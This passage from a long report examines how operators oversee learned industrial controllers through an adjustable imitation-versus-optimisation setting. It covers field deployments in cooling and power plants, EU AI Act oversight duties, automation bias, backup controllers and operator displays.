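The sensor fault would show whether operators understand that setting λ to 0 can't help when the imitation model relies on the same faulty sensor. The runs without a fault are needed because an operator who always sets λ to 0 would avoid many of the other faults but gain nothing from the new controller.

The main outcomes would be how often operators respond suitably before damage occurs, how often they retreat without cause, and the true return over the session. Before each change of λ, operators would predict how it will affect output and vibration. The accuracy of these predictions would measure understanding, and a disconnected dial couldn't improve it. Ratings of trust, control and workload would come last. Before revealing whether the dial was connected, the researchers would ask operators whether it seemed to work.

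A comparison of two separate groups needs about 39 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in suitable responses from 50% to 80%. If one group tries all three working arrangements in varying order and another gets the disconnected dial, the total is 78. That is more than twice the number of air traffic controllers in the study by Westin and colleagues, so recruiting enough professionals would be difficult. Students could help test the displays and training, but Logg, Minson and Moore's finding is a good reason not to let them replace operators in the main experiment. Some operators should then keep the dial for several weeks, because people who watch a plant closely for two hours may pay less attention once the novelty wears off.

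## Deployed controllers: what operators can set in practice

A limited search found no published account of a plant, vehicle or robot in regular use whose operators can change how closely a learned controller follows logged behaviour. Siemens is the obvious place to look, because LION's developers worked there. The code that Swazinna and colleagues published reproduces their simulations and mentions no plant, and Swazinna describes conditioned policies as a promising path to future deployments. Siemens does use reinforcement learning in industry. Anyscale's *Reinforcement learning in the physical world* (2022), a summary of a conference talk, lists deployments in steel, paper, power plants, factory automation and mobility, but mentions no such setting. Companies rarely publish details of their customers' control rooms, so such a setting may be in use but unreported.

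In the best-documented deployments, operators could limit the controller's actions, decide how many machines it ran, or switch it off, but engineers fixed its level of caution beforehand.

### Four deployments

Three of the four deployed systems control cooling. Google's data centres had a learned cooling controller by 2018 (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*). *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of a similar controller, BCOOLER, on a university campus and in a building with shops, flats and a clinic. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that controlled the air-cooling units in two server rooms in China. The fourth system, described in *DeepThermal*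 (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021), recommends combustion settings at four Chinese coal-fired power plants.

| Site | Logged data | Limits on the controller | Return to the old way of running | Trial | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | Operating data, growing to over 80 million training examples | Safety constraints defined by operators, within a deliberately narrow range | Operators can exit at any time; automatic after a violation | Nine months, compared with past performance | Efficiency 12% better at first, later about 30% |
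| Campus and mixed-use building | Less than a year from the old controller, then BCOOLER's own data | 59 limits on actions and 24 on sensor readings | Manual switch; automatic after a serious violation or if no action is allowed | Three months at each site, alternating daily with the old controller | 9% and 13% less energy |
| Two server rooms | 20 and 15 months | 4 cooling units, then 6, then all; penalties for high temperatures | Units outside the trial stayed under the old controller | Over 2,000 hours in 2024 | 14–21% less cooling energy per unit of server energy |
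| Coal plants | One to two years of human operation | Penalties for breaking limits on load, pressure and temperature | Operators make every change themselves | Mostly 1 to 1.5 hours, before and after | Combustion efficiency up by at most 0.31–0.65 percentage points |

None of the four publications reports how often operators overruled the controller or switched it off. Luo and colleagues mention that BCOOLER lost control of the plant often enough for them to build tools for finding data faults, but they give no count.

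Researchers also disagree about how to classify Google's system, though the classification makes little difference to what operators could choose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source. Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, describe the system's core algorithm as similar to BCOOLER's.

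### Limits, scope and a switch

Google's operators defined a list of safety constraints, and each site's local control system checked every action again before carrying it out. Gamble and Gao write that they kept the controller within a narrow range for reliability, giving up some energy savings, and planned to widen the range later. This resembles starting at a low λ, but limiting the range of allowed values doesn't always keep the controller close to the old behaviour. If the old controller chills water to 44°F and the new one may choose between 43 and 45, they can differ by at most one degree. But if the old controller's rules call for 48°F in cold weather, the new one has to differ by at least three degrees to stay within its limits.

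Luo and colleagues found the limits difficult to write down, because building managers could easily recognise an unacceptable situation but had never had to list all such situations in advance. Some combinations of limits left BCOOLER with no permitted action. In other cases, the limits blocked actions that BCOOLER would have chosen and that the old controller did take. The researchers worked with Trane, which supplied the building controls, to relax those limits during the trial. This gave BCOOLER more freedom, but each change took discussion and debugging rather than a simple adjustment to a setting.

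In the server rooms, the data-centre operator first let the learned policy control only four of the 10 or 11 cooling units, then expanded the trial after seeing results. This is the gradual approach that Swazinna and colleagues recommend, applied to the number of machines. The units still on the old controller could probably compensate for some mistakes. But those four units ran the new policy at full strength from the start, so staff never saw it imitate the old behaviour first.

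BCOOLER could take over only after an operator flipped a switch. Both Trane and the researchers could turn it off if its recommendations made them uncomfortable, but only Trane could turn it back on. Such a switch restores the old controller itself rather than an imitation of it, but has no intermediate settings.

The coal-plant operators had the most direct control. For each valve or other control, a screen showed the recommended value below the current one, and the operators decided what to change. An operator could open a valve from 40% to 45% when the system recommended 50%, which amounts to an informal proximity setting for that action. Zhan and colleagues did not test such partial changes, and several partly followed recommendations might work badly together. The display also encouraged full compliance by marking large differences in red and medium ones in yellow for correction.

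Giving operators this much control also creates work for them. Google had used a recommendation system since 2016, and its operators reported that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. They asked for similar savings without the manual work, which led to the automatic version.

### Who chose the level of caution

The server-room controller has a proximity parameter in the strict sense, but engineers set it before deployment. Its policy maximises

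αQ − (π(s) − a)² − (a physics penalty).

The first two terms are those of TD3+BC. The last term penalises actions for which the learned model of the room's temperatures breaks time-reversal symmetry, the principle that the underlying physical laws also hold when time runs backwards. Zhan and colleagues tuned α between 2.5 and 10. Without the physics penalty, this range corresponds to λ = α/(1 + α) between 0.71 and 0.91. A cautious operator using LION would start with a much lower λ.

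They selected models by evaluating them offline and inspecting their proposed actions before giving them control. They report that increasing α moderately can improve energy savings, but don't give separate results for each value. The experiments therefore show that a policy trained with such a parameter can run a real cooling system, but not what would happen if someone adjusted α during operation.

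BCOOLER's caution parameter, also written α, instead sets how heavily the controller penalises disagreement among ten neural networks that predict each possible action's energy use. The controller normally picks the action with the lowest sum of average prediction and α times the disagreement. Suppose one action has an average prediction of 500 kW and a disagreement of 5 kW, and another has 490 kW and 20 kW. At α = 1, the sums are 505 and 510, so the controller picks the first action. At α = 0.5, they are 502.5 and 500, so it picks the second.

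Luo and colleagues fixed α at 1. It would be a poor setting for operators to adjust, because the controller normally adds the disagreement but subtracts it on the 5% of decisions when it explores. Raising α would therefore make the controller more cautious on most decisions but less cautious when it explores. In the example, the second action's advantage during exploration grows from 10 kW at α = 0 to 25 kW at α = 1. With a decision every five minutes, the controller takes about 14 exploratory actions in each full day of control.

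DeepThermal's designers set a threshold β_p, which determines how unusual a simulated situation must be before training penalises its reward. At 10%, the penalty applies only to situations at least as unusual as the rarest tenth of the logged data. At 40%, it applies to many more. In tests on simulated robots, 10% worked better with varied data and 40% with narrower data. The plant operators' screen showed the resulting recommendations but had no control for this threshold.

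### How strong the measurements are

The trials by Luo and colleagues provide the strongest evidence of energy savings. The two controllers alternated daily, so they faced similar weather and demand. The researchers left out the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. They had tuned the old controller beforehand, which made it harder to beat. Both trials ran between the warm and cool seasons, and savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, so the results may not hold for a whole year.

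These savings came from a system that retrained every day as it ran, so they don't show how well a policy can do with old logs alone. The old controller followed fixed rules, so many actions hardly varied in its data, and early versions of BCOOLER's networks predicted the results without using the actions. The researchers chose the inputs more carefully and eventually trained only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although they had about ten times as much from the old controller. The trials were too short to measure how much each part of the system contributed to the savings.

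A good action can look like a mistake when it is unfamiliar. In one case the water supply had to stay at or below 45°F, but a chiller's own sensor read two degrees higher than the main one. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which produced water at 45°F. An operator who preferred familiar settings might have prevented this. But if a technician had then recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setting would have made the water too warm until BCOOLER adapted.

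The server-room evidence is more mixed. The largest reported savings, 20% and 21%, come from comparing days in October and November with days under the old controller in May. Tests before and after an autumn handover also showed clear drops in energy use, which makes a purely seasonal explanation less likely. In a longer test, the learned policy ran four units for 14 days, and then the old controller ran them for 14 days. The learned policy used less cooling energy at every level of server load. The 20% and 21% figures apply only to the air-cooling units. In the second room, full control saved energy equal to about 1.2% of what the servers used.

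Zhan and colleagues report no temperature violations in the commercial rooms. On a small test system with 22 servers, where they could take more risks, CQL used less energy than some other methods but let the air get too warm. They caution that penalties in the reward may not guarantee safety in unusual conditions.

The coal-plant results are the hardest to interpret, because each reported gain is the highest efficiency during a test minus the starting value. Random variation alone can produce a gain by this measure. If 60 independent readings varied with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points and nothing improved, the highest would be about 0.23 points above a typical starting value. Other signs point to better combustion, including a fall in unburnt carbon in the ash from 0.56% to 0.38% in one test. But the tests had no comparison group, so it is unclear what the operators would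 have achieved in the same hour without the recommendations.

Google reports figures for a longer period, but compares performance with a historical baseline rather than with the old controller under the same conditions. The graph plots a trailing twelve-month average, although direct control had been running for only nine months. Gamble and Gao don't explain what the earlier months include.

### Speed profiles in Tesla cars

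Tesla drivers can choose a speed profile for Full Self-Driving, the company's learned driver-assistance system. According to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*, Tesla has said that the "Mad Max" profile drives faster and changes lanes more often than "Hurry". These profiles let people adjust a widely available learned controller while using it, but they set how assertively the car drives rather than how closely it follows logged behaviour.

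Lowering a controller's assertiveness can move it further from the logged behaviour. If most drivers in a log exceed the speed limit by 5 miles per hour, a profile that keeps to the limit is further from the log than one that speeds slightly. Turning assertiveness down may be sensible, but it doesn't restore a known driver's behaviour, which is what λ = 0 is meant to do.

In October 2025 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked Tesla about its Mad Max mode after drivers reported on social media that cars using it could exceed speed limits. Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025) quotes the agency as saying that the human driver is "fully responsible for driving the vehicle". Earlier that month, NHTSA had opened a wider investigation into 2.9 million Tesla vehicles with Full Self-Driving,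 reviewing 58 reports of traffic-safety violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries.

Those figures cover the whole driving system, so they don't show that Mad Max caused any of the crashes. OECD's *Tesla's FSD 'Mad Max' Mode Promotes Aggressive, Law-Breaking AI Driving* (2025) classified the profile as a hazard rather than an incident, because the news report it assessed described a plausible risk but no new harm. Investigators would need to know the distance driven in each profile and allow for differences in roads, traffic and drivers to estimate the profile's effect. People who choose the fastest profile may also supervise the car differently.

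### What field reports leave open

These deployments show that learned controllers can run real equipment for weeks or months, and that some organisations will give them more control after a successful start. Managers usually made that decision, though, so it is weak evidence of whether individual operators trusted the system. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployments has not kept up with the sophistication of the algorithms.

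Selective reporting could make learned control look better than it is. Developers wrote all four accounts, and organisations have more reason to publish successes than failures. Suppose 20 sites try a controller that has no effect, and each measures its savings with a standard error of 5 percentage points. If only the four sites with the best results publish, they will report average savings of about 7%. Milder selection can occur within one publication. DeepThermal's developers report successful tests at all four power plants, but give detailed measurements for only two.

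Even complete records from a plant with a proximity setting, λ, might not reveal the setting's effect. Operators might raise λ in calm weather and lower it when something looks wrong. High values would then coincide with good results even if λ made no difference. Randomly assigning λ each day, within a range the operators accept, would largely remove this problem. A 90-day trial could compare two settings for 45 days each or five settings for 18 days each. With five settings, the uncertainty in comparing any two would be about 1.6 times as large.

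## Human oversight: what the setting gives an operator and what it does not

Operators of deployed controllers have had limits, switches and manual control, but no setting for how closely the controller follows logged behaviour, so the case for adding one still rests mostly on argument. The strongest argument is that an operator could respond to a problem before anyone has worked out its cause.

### The case for the setting

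Besides allowing a gradual start from familiar behaviour, λ lets the operator return to it immediately, as Swazinna and colleagues point out. Without λ, an operator who objects to a policy has to report the problem and wait for engineers to retrain and redeploy the policy. Meanwhile, the turbine either keeps running under the old policy or stands still.

An operator may object to something the reward leaves out, such as vibration. Swazinna adds that an operator may recognise a dangerous state before the turbine reaches it. Suppose the reward counts only electricity, and a policy gains 2% by running the rotor near a speed at which the tower resonates. That policy scores better on every measure used in training, but a technician who hears the tower hum can lower λ without expressing the objection as a formula.

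LION's policy is also deterministic, partly because Swazinna and colleagues expect practitioners to distrust random behaviour. Given the same recent readings and λ, it always chooses the same action, so an operator can learn what to expect.

Swazinna and colleagues say their work is in line with that of Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who studies how people use machines. Shneiderman treats human control and automation as two separate scales and argues that a good design can score highly on both, whereas an older view puts them at opposite ends of one scale. A digital camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically, while the photographer chooses the subject and the moment and can change the exposure. With LION, the policy chooses an action every few seconds and the operator decides how far the policy may depart from the logged behaviour.

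An operator often can't predict what a higher λ will do, may need hundreds of runs to measure its effect, and can't undo a cracked blade. A photographer, by contrast, sees the effect of a changed exposure immediately and can delete a bad picture. Whether λ gives an operator a high level of control therefore depends on what else the control room provides.

### What Article 14 requires

Swazinna and colleagues suggested that the law might come to require more human control, citing the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, which named human autonomy and oversight as a key requirement. The EU's AI Act now has a binding oversight rule for systems it classes as high-risk. The current text of *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers (the organisations that develop a system or sell it under their name) to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The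 table compares what λ gives an operator with what overseers must be able to do.

| Duty | What λ contributes | What an operator still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits | Small steps show how its behaviour changes | Information about conditions missing from the log |
| Monitor it and notice anomalies | λ = 0 provides known behaviour for comparison | Displays, alarms and enough time to watch |
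| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | A reason to pay attention while λ is rising, but little once it has settled | Training and regular checks |
| Interpret its output correctly | Nothing directly | The old controller's action, shown beside the new one |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | A way to change all later actions at once | Manual control, or a switch to the old controller |
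| Intervene or stop it | A way to intervene | A stop that leaves the plant in a safe state |

These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and none of them requires an adjustable setting. A fixed policy with good displays, manual control and a stop button could meet them all. Providing only λ would probably not be enough, because LION's network still chooses every action at λ = 0. Changing λ lets the operator alter how the AI system behaves, but not stop using it.

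The last duty requires that overseers be able to intervene in the system's operation *or* interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, so a provider could claim that λ alone satisfies it. Relying on that reading would be unwise for a machine that can hurt people.

### Which industrial controllers are high-risk

A system can become high-risk in two ways, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026):

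- **Regulated products.** The system is a product covered by the EU laws in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a safety assessment by an outside body.
- **Listed uses.** The system has a use named in Annex III. For industry, the main entry covers safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

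Both depend heavily on the term "safety component", which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) redefined in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. According to the regulation's explanatory text, this excludes systems intended solely for performance optimisation or automation. A controller that only raises a turbine's output therefore seems to be exempt.

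However, the definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, and a controller that lets the rotor overspeed could qualify. The draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* suggest that it matters whether separate systems provide the protection. They exclude a tool that forecasts demand to optimise an electricity grid, because other systems handle the core safety functions, but include a system that directs traffic at junctions, because a malfunction could cause collisions. The guidelines date from May 2026, before the definition changed, so they are only an indication.

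The table applies these rules to four controllers. The classifications are inferences from the draft examples and the new definition, not official decisions.

| Controller | Probable status | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Raises a turbine's output, behind separate overspeed protection | Not high-risk | – |
| Also has the job of preventing overspeed | High-risk, as part of electricity supply | 2 December 2027 |
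| Optimises a data centre's cooling, behind separate temperature protection | Not high-risk, although a fire-alarm controller in the same building would be | – |
| Performs a safety function in a factory robot that needs outside assessment | High-risk, with duties set by machinery law | 2 August 2028 |

The 2026 amendment also requires high-risk uses listed in Annex III to comply from 2 December 2027, and regulated products from 2 August 2028. The original general date was 2 August 2026, but the technical standards were late.

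Under the amendment, Article 14 does not apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. A wind turbine is a machine, so a safety controller that the manufacturer builds into it could fall under these rules too.

A controller already in service before the relevant date is exempt from the duties unless its design changes significantly. Adjusting λ within the provider's built-in range would probably not count as a significant change, but retraining the policy on new logs might.

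Adding λ would not take a controller out of the high-risk category. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the draft guidelines base classification on a system's intended purpose, so human involvement does not prevent a high-risk classification. Article 14 will therefore not apply to many controllers that optimise performance, and where it does apply, λ alone will not be enough to comply.

### Returning to λ = 0 does not return the plant to its old state

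Setting λ to 0 brings back the old rule for choosing actions, but the turbine starts from whatever state the new policy left it in, and that state may not appear in the imitation model's training data. Suppose the technicians kept the rotor between 10 and 12 revolutions per minute and pitched the blades by one extra degree for every revolution per minute above 11. At a high λ, the rotor reaches 15. An imitation model that continues the technicians' pattern pitches the blades by 4 extra degrees, whereas the technicians would have shut the turbine down. The model can't learn to do this from the log because the technicians never let the rotor run that fast.

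LION's training does not prepare its policy for this moment either, because λ stays the same throughout each simulated run. Training therefore covers imitation (λ = 0) only in logged states and the states that imitation leads to, not in states that only free optimisation at a high λ would have reached.

A designer could add training runs in which λ drops to 0 partway, similar to how ACORD's training moves its sliders during an episode. That would teach the policy to match the imitation model in these states, but the imitation model's predictions would be unreliable there. It would be safer to train the policy to return the plant to well-recorded conditions before imitating. The transition models used for such training would also be less accurate far from the log.

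The operator's initial check at λ = 0 shows only that imitation works from ordinary conditions. Swazinna and colleagues accept that imitation is not guaranteed to work in general, though they had no trouble with it in their experiments. Raising λ in small steps reduces the risk, because the states the turbine visits at λ = 0.35 will usually overlap with those it visits at 0.3.

After each increase in λ, operators could briefly set it to 0 and measure how long the turbine takes to return to its usual range. If it takes five minutes from λ = 0.1, six from 0.2 and twenty from 0.3, the jump to twenty is a warning, even if output has risen at every step. The test would let operators discover poor recovery while the controller is still close to the logged behaviour. However, nobody appears to have tried this procedure, and the extra changes of λ may cause problems.

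### The setting is not a stop control

A turbine at λ = 0 is still running. If a blade is loose, the operator has to turn the blades out of the wind and apply the brake, whatever the policy recommends. Other plants need a different safe state. In a server room, switching off the cooling would cause the harm the operator wants to prevent, so the controller has to hand over to another one. The designer must build this stop separately for each plant, and it must work even if the computer running the policy has failed.

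A gradual control can still be useful alongside a stop, because weaker evidence is enough to justify using it. Suppose a fault would cause €20,000 of damage, stopping the turbine costs €500 in lost output, and lowering λ costs €10. Stopping is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 2.5%. If lowering λ would also prevent the damage, it is worthwhile above 0.05%. A technician with a vague suspicion would therefore have good reason to lower λ but not to stop the turbine.

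The calculation fails if lowering λ doesn't fix the fault. A broken sensor gives the policy wrong readings at every setting, so an operator who tries a lower λ first loses time. Operators therefore need simple rules for when to stop immediately instead of lowering λ, such as when any reading exceeds a fixed limit or any sensor's reading conflicts with its neighbour's.

To guard against damage that appears late, the control could block any increase until the slowest known effect has had time to show, while always allowing decreases. This works only for effects that engineers know about.

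### One number cannot correct one fault

Lowering λ reduces every departure from the old behaviour, good or bad. Suppose that at λ = 0.5 a turbine produces 4% more electricity and vibrates 30% more, and that the operator accepts at most 10% more vibration. If both effects are proportional to λ, the operator has to lower λ to about 0.17, which cuts the gain to about 1.3%. If all the extra vibration comes from one narrow range of rotor speeds, a rule against running at those speeds might remove it and keep most of the 4%.

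But λ is useful until someone finds that range. The operator can lower it knowing only that the turbine vibrated less under the old controller. Engineers can then look for the cause and add a limit, or add vibration to the reward and retrain the policy. After either change, the operator can raise λ again.

Lowering λ makes a fault worse if the fault comes from the logged behaviour. If the technicians always reacted too slowly to a certain kind of gust, the policy at λ = 0 will react slowly too. An operator who thinks of 0 as the safe setting will then move λ in the wrong direction.

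### An operator with many turbines

So far, the operator has been watching one turbine. An operator responsible for 50 turbines who spends two minutes on each needs 100 minutes to check them all. If a fault appears at a random time and causes damage after 30 minutes, the operator has only a 30% chance of checking that turbine in time.

Alarms help the operator, but false alarms add up across many turbines. If an alarm system checks each of 50 turbines once an hour and gives a false alarm in 1% of checks, it produces 12 false alarms a day. With one real fault a month, that is about 360 false alarms for every true one, and the operator will probably start to ignore them. Too few alarms can cause a different problem. After months without trouble at λ = 0.4, an operator may come to rely on the controller without checking it, a tendency called *automation bias*.

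Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for reducing this bias between providers and deployers, the organisations that use the system. Awareness is a weak remedy for the operator of 50 turbines, who still has only two minutes for each.

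Software could direct the operator's attention to where it is most useful. *Scaled Autonomy* (Swamy, Reddy and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 12 people, who each managed four simulated robots in a video game. The robots moved by themselves unless the person took one over. A model learned from these choices which robot each person would prefer to control. The participants then managed 12 robots, either choosing for themselves or letting the model switch them to a new robot every 15 time steps. Participants and their robots did significantly better together when the model chose. Participants also rated the task's ease at 4.50 on a seven-point scale with the model, compared with 2.92 when they chose for themselves.

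A similar model could direct an operator to the turbine whose λ most needs attention. But because it would learn from past interventions, it might miss a new kind of fault, and the operator could also come to over-rely on it. The participants also steered the robots themselves and could see where the robots were going. It is harder to judge from a few gauges whether λ is too high, and two minutes may not be enough.

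A program could also lower λ automatically when a reading crosses a threshold. It would react within seconds on all 50 turbines, and a false alarm would slightly reduce output instead of distracting the operator. The operator would then mainly decide when to raise λ again, which is rarely urgent.

### Who answers for the setting

Suppose a blade cracks while λ is at 0.4. The designer knew that the log contained hardly any strong gusts, but the operator saw only a dial and a power reading. Because the records show that the operator chose the value, the blame would shift from the designer to someone who could not judge the risk. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar warning that too many people see human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying once a person is checking the AI.

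This problem comes from how an organisation divides the work, which it can change. Article 14 allows providers to build some oversight measures into the system and leave others to the deployer. The designer could set a maximum λ for each range of wind speeds, based on how much data the log holds for that range. Operators could choose any value up to that maximum, but raising the maximum would need an engineer's approval. Anyone on duty could lower λ without approval. The system would also record what the screen showed whenever someone changed λ, so that investigators could judge the decision by what the operator knew at the time.

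### Other forms of control

Each of the other common controls does something that λ can't, and all of them can work alongside it.

| Control | Advantage over λ | Main weakness | How to combine it with λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limits | Block a known danger at every setting | Somebody has to know the danger and write it down | Check each action after the policy has chosen it |
| Verified backup controller | Engineers have shown that it can recover the plant | Needs a good enough model of the plant | Let it take over whatever the value of λ |
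| Set of recommended actions | A person can use knowledge that the log lacks | Too slow for decisions every few seconds | Use λ for routine actions and ask about major ones |
| Manual override | Allows any action | Needs skill and full attention | Resume at a low λ afterwards |

The backup controller comes from the *Simplex* design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed for systems where failure is dangerous. An unverified complex controller normally runs the plant, with a verified simple controller as backup. A monitor switches to the simple controller while that controller can still bring the plant back to safety.

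The monitor has to hand over to the backup controller well before the rotor reaches its speed limit. Suppose the limit is 16 revolutions per minute (rpm), the backup controller needs four seconds to turn the blades out of the wind, and the worst expected gust could add 0.5 rpm every second. The rotor could gain 2 rpm in those four seconds, so the monitor has to act by 14 rpm. If it checks the speed only once a second, it has to act by 13.5 rpm, because the rotor could gain another 0.5 rpm between checks.

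The backup controller solves the problem with returning to λ = 0, because engineers have shown that it works from every state in which it might take over. They need a model of the turbine to show this, but a rough one with pessimistic assumptions, like the gust in the example, can be enough to prove that a simple controller slows the rotor in time. A model that rough would not be enough to find the most productive way to run the turbine. A designer could therefore use the backup controller for emergencies and let the operator adjust λ when the turbine's behaviour is unsatisfactory but not dangerous.

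In 2020, Shengpu Tang and colleagues proposed a learned policy that offers a doctor several treatments with similar estimated values and lets the doctor choose one. In the three-action example from the theory section, a system that offers every action with an estimated value within 1 of the best would list trimming and hard pitching. A technician who knows that hard pitching damages the turbine would choose trimming, which has a true value of 1, compared with −2 for hard pitching. The technician could not have applied that knowledge by setting a single λ. Offering a choice of actions suits a decision made once an hour, such as whether to shut down before a storm, but not one made every few seconds.

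### What the operator's screen should show

To use λ well, an operator has to know what the controller is doing differently, whether the log supports it and whether it is working. The table lists what a screen would need to show. Swazinna and colleagues did not test a display with operators, so the evidence for each item comes from simulations or other kinds of system.

| Item | How to calculate it | Evidence so far |
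|---|---|---|
| The reference policy's action | Run the imitation model or the old program alongside the new policy | Untested with λ; a related display helped air traffic controllers notice when they disagreed with a model |
| Current distance from it | Average the difference between the two actions over recent steps | Rose steadily with λ in LION's simulations; untested as a display |
| Data coverage | Count similar situations in the log | Laroche and colleagues used such a score inside a simulated controller; untested as a display |
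| Model disagreement | Compare the predictions of the four transition models | BCOOLER used a similar measure inside a working controller; untested as a display |
| Return, with its uncertainty | Average the return since the last change of λ and add a confidence interval | Standard in research; untested as a guide for operators |

Operators should read these items together. Suppose that at λ = 0.3 the policy pitches the blades by 6 degrees where the reference policy would choose 3. The four models agree closely, predicting between 2.0 and 2.1 megawatts. But only 12 of the log's 100,000 rows record similar situations, and models trained on the same few rows can easily agree on a wrong answer. Output is up by 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.3% to 3.7%, so there may be no gain. An operator who saw only the models' agreement and the higher output might raise λ, but the full set of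 readings is a reason to wait or to go back a step.

Low coverage also makes the reference action less reliable, so in a record storm the screen should clearly label it as the imitation model's guess. Otherwise an operator might set λ to 0 based on a comparison that means very little.

Operators may find examples from the log easier to understand than a coverage score. Swazinna mentions a medical tool that shows doctors images of past patients similar to the current one, together with their diagnoses. A turbine's screen could likewise show the three most similar moments in the log, what the technicians did and what happened next. If the most similar moment was recorded at half the current wind speed, the operator would see at once that the log offers little guidance.

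More information can also make a screen harder to use. In a pilot study, Swamy and colleagues showed people all 12 robots and highlighted the one that most needed help. Participants tended to get confused and preferred having the program switch them to that robot automatically. A screen for many turbines may work better if it shows only λ and one overall warning for each, and opens the full set of readings when the operator selects a turbine or tries to raise its λ.
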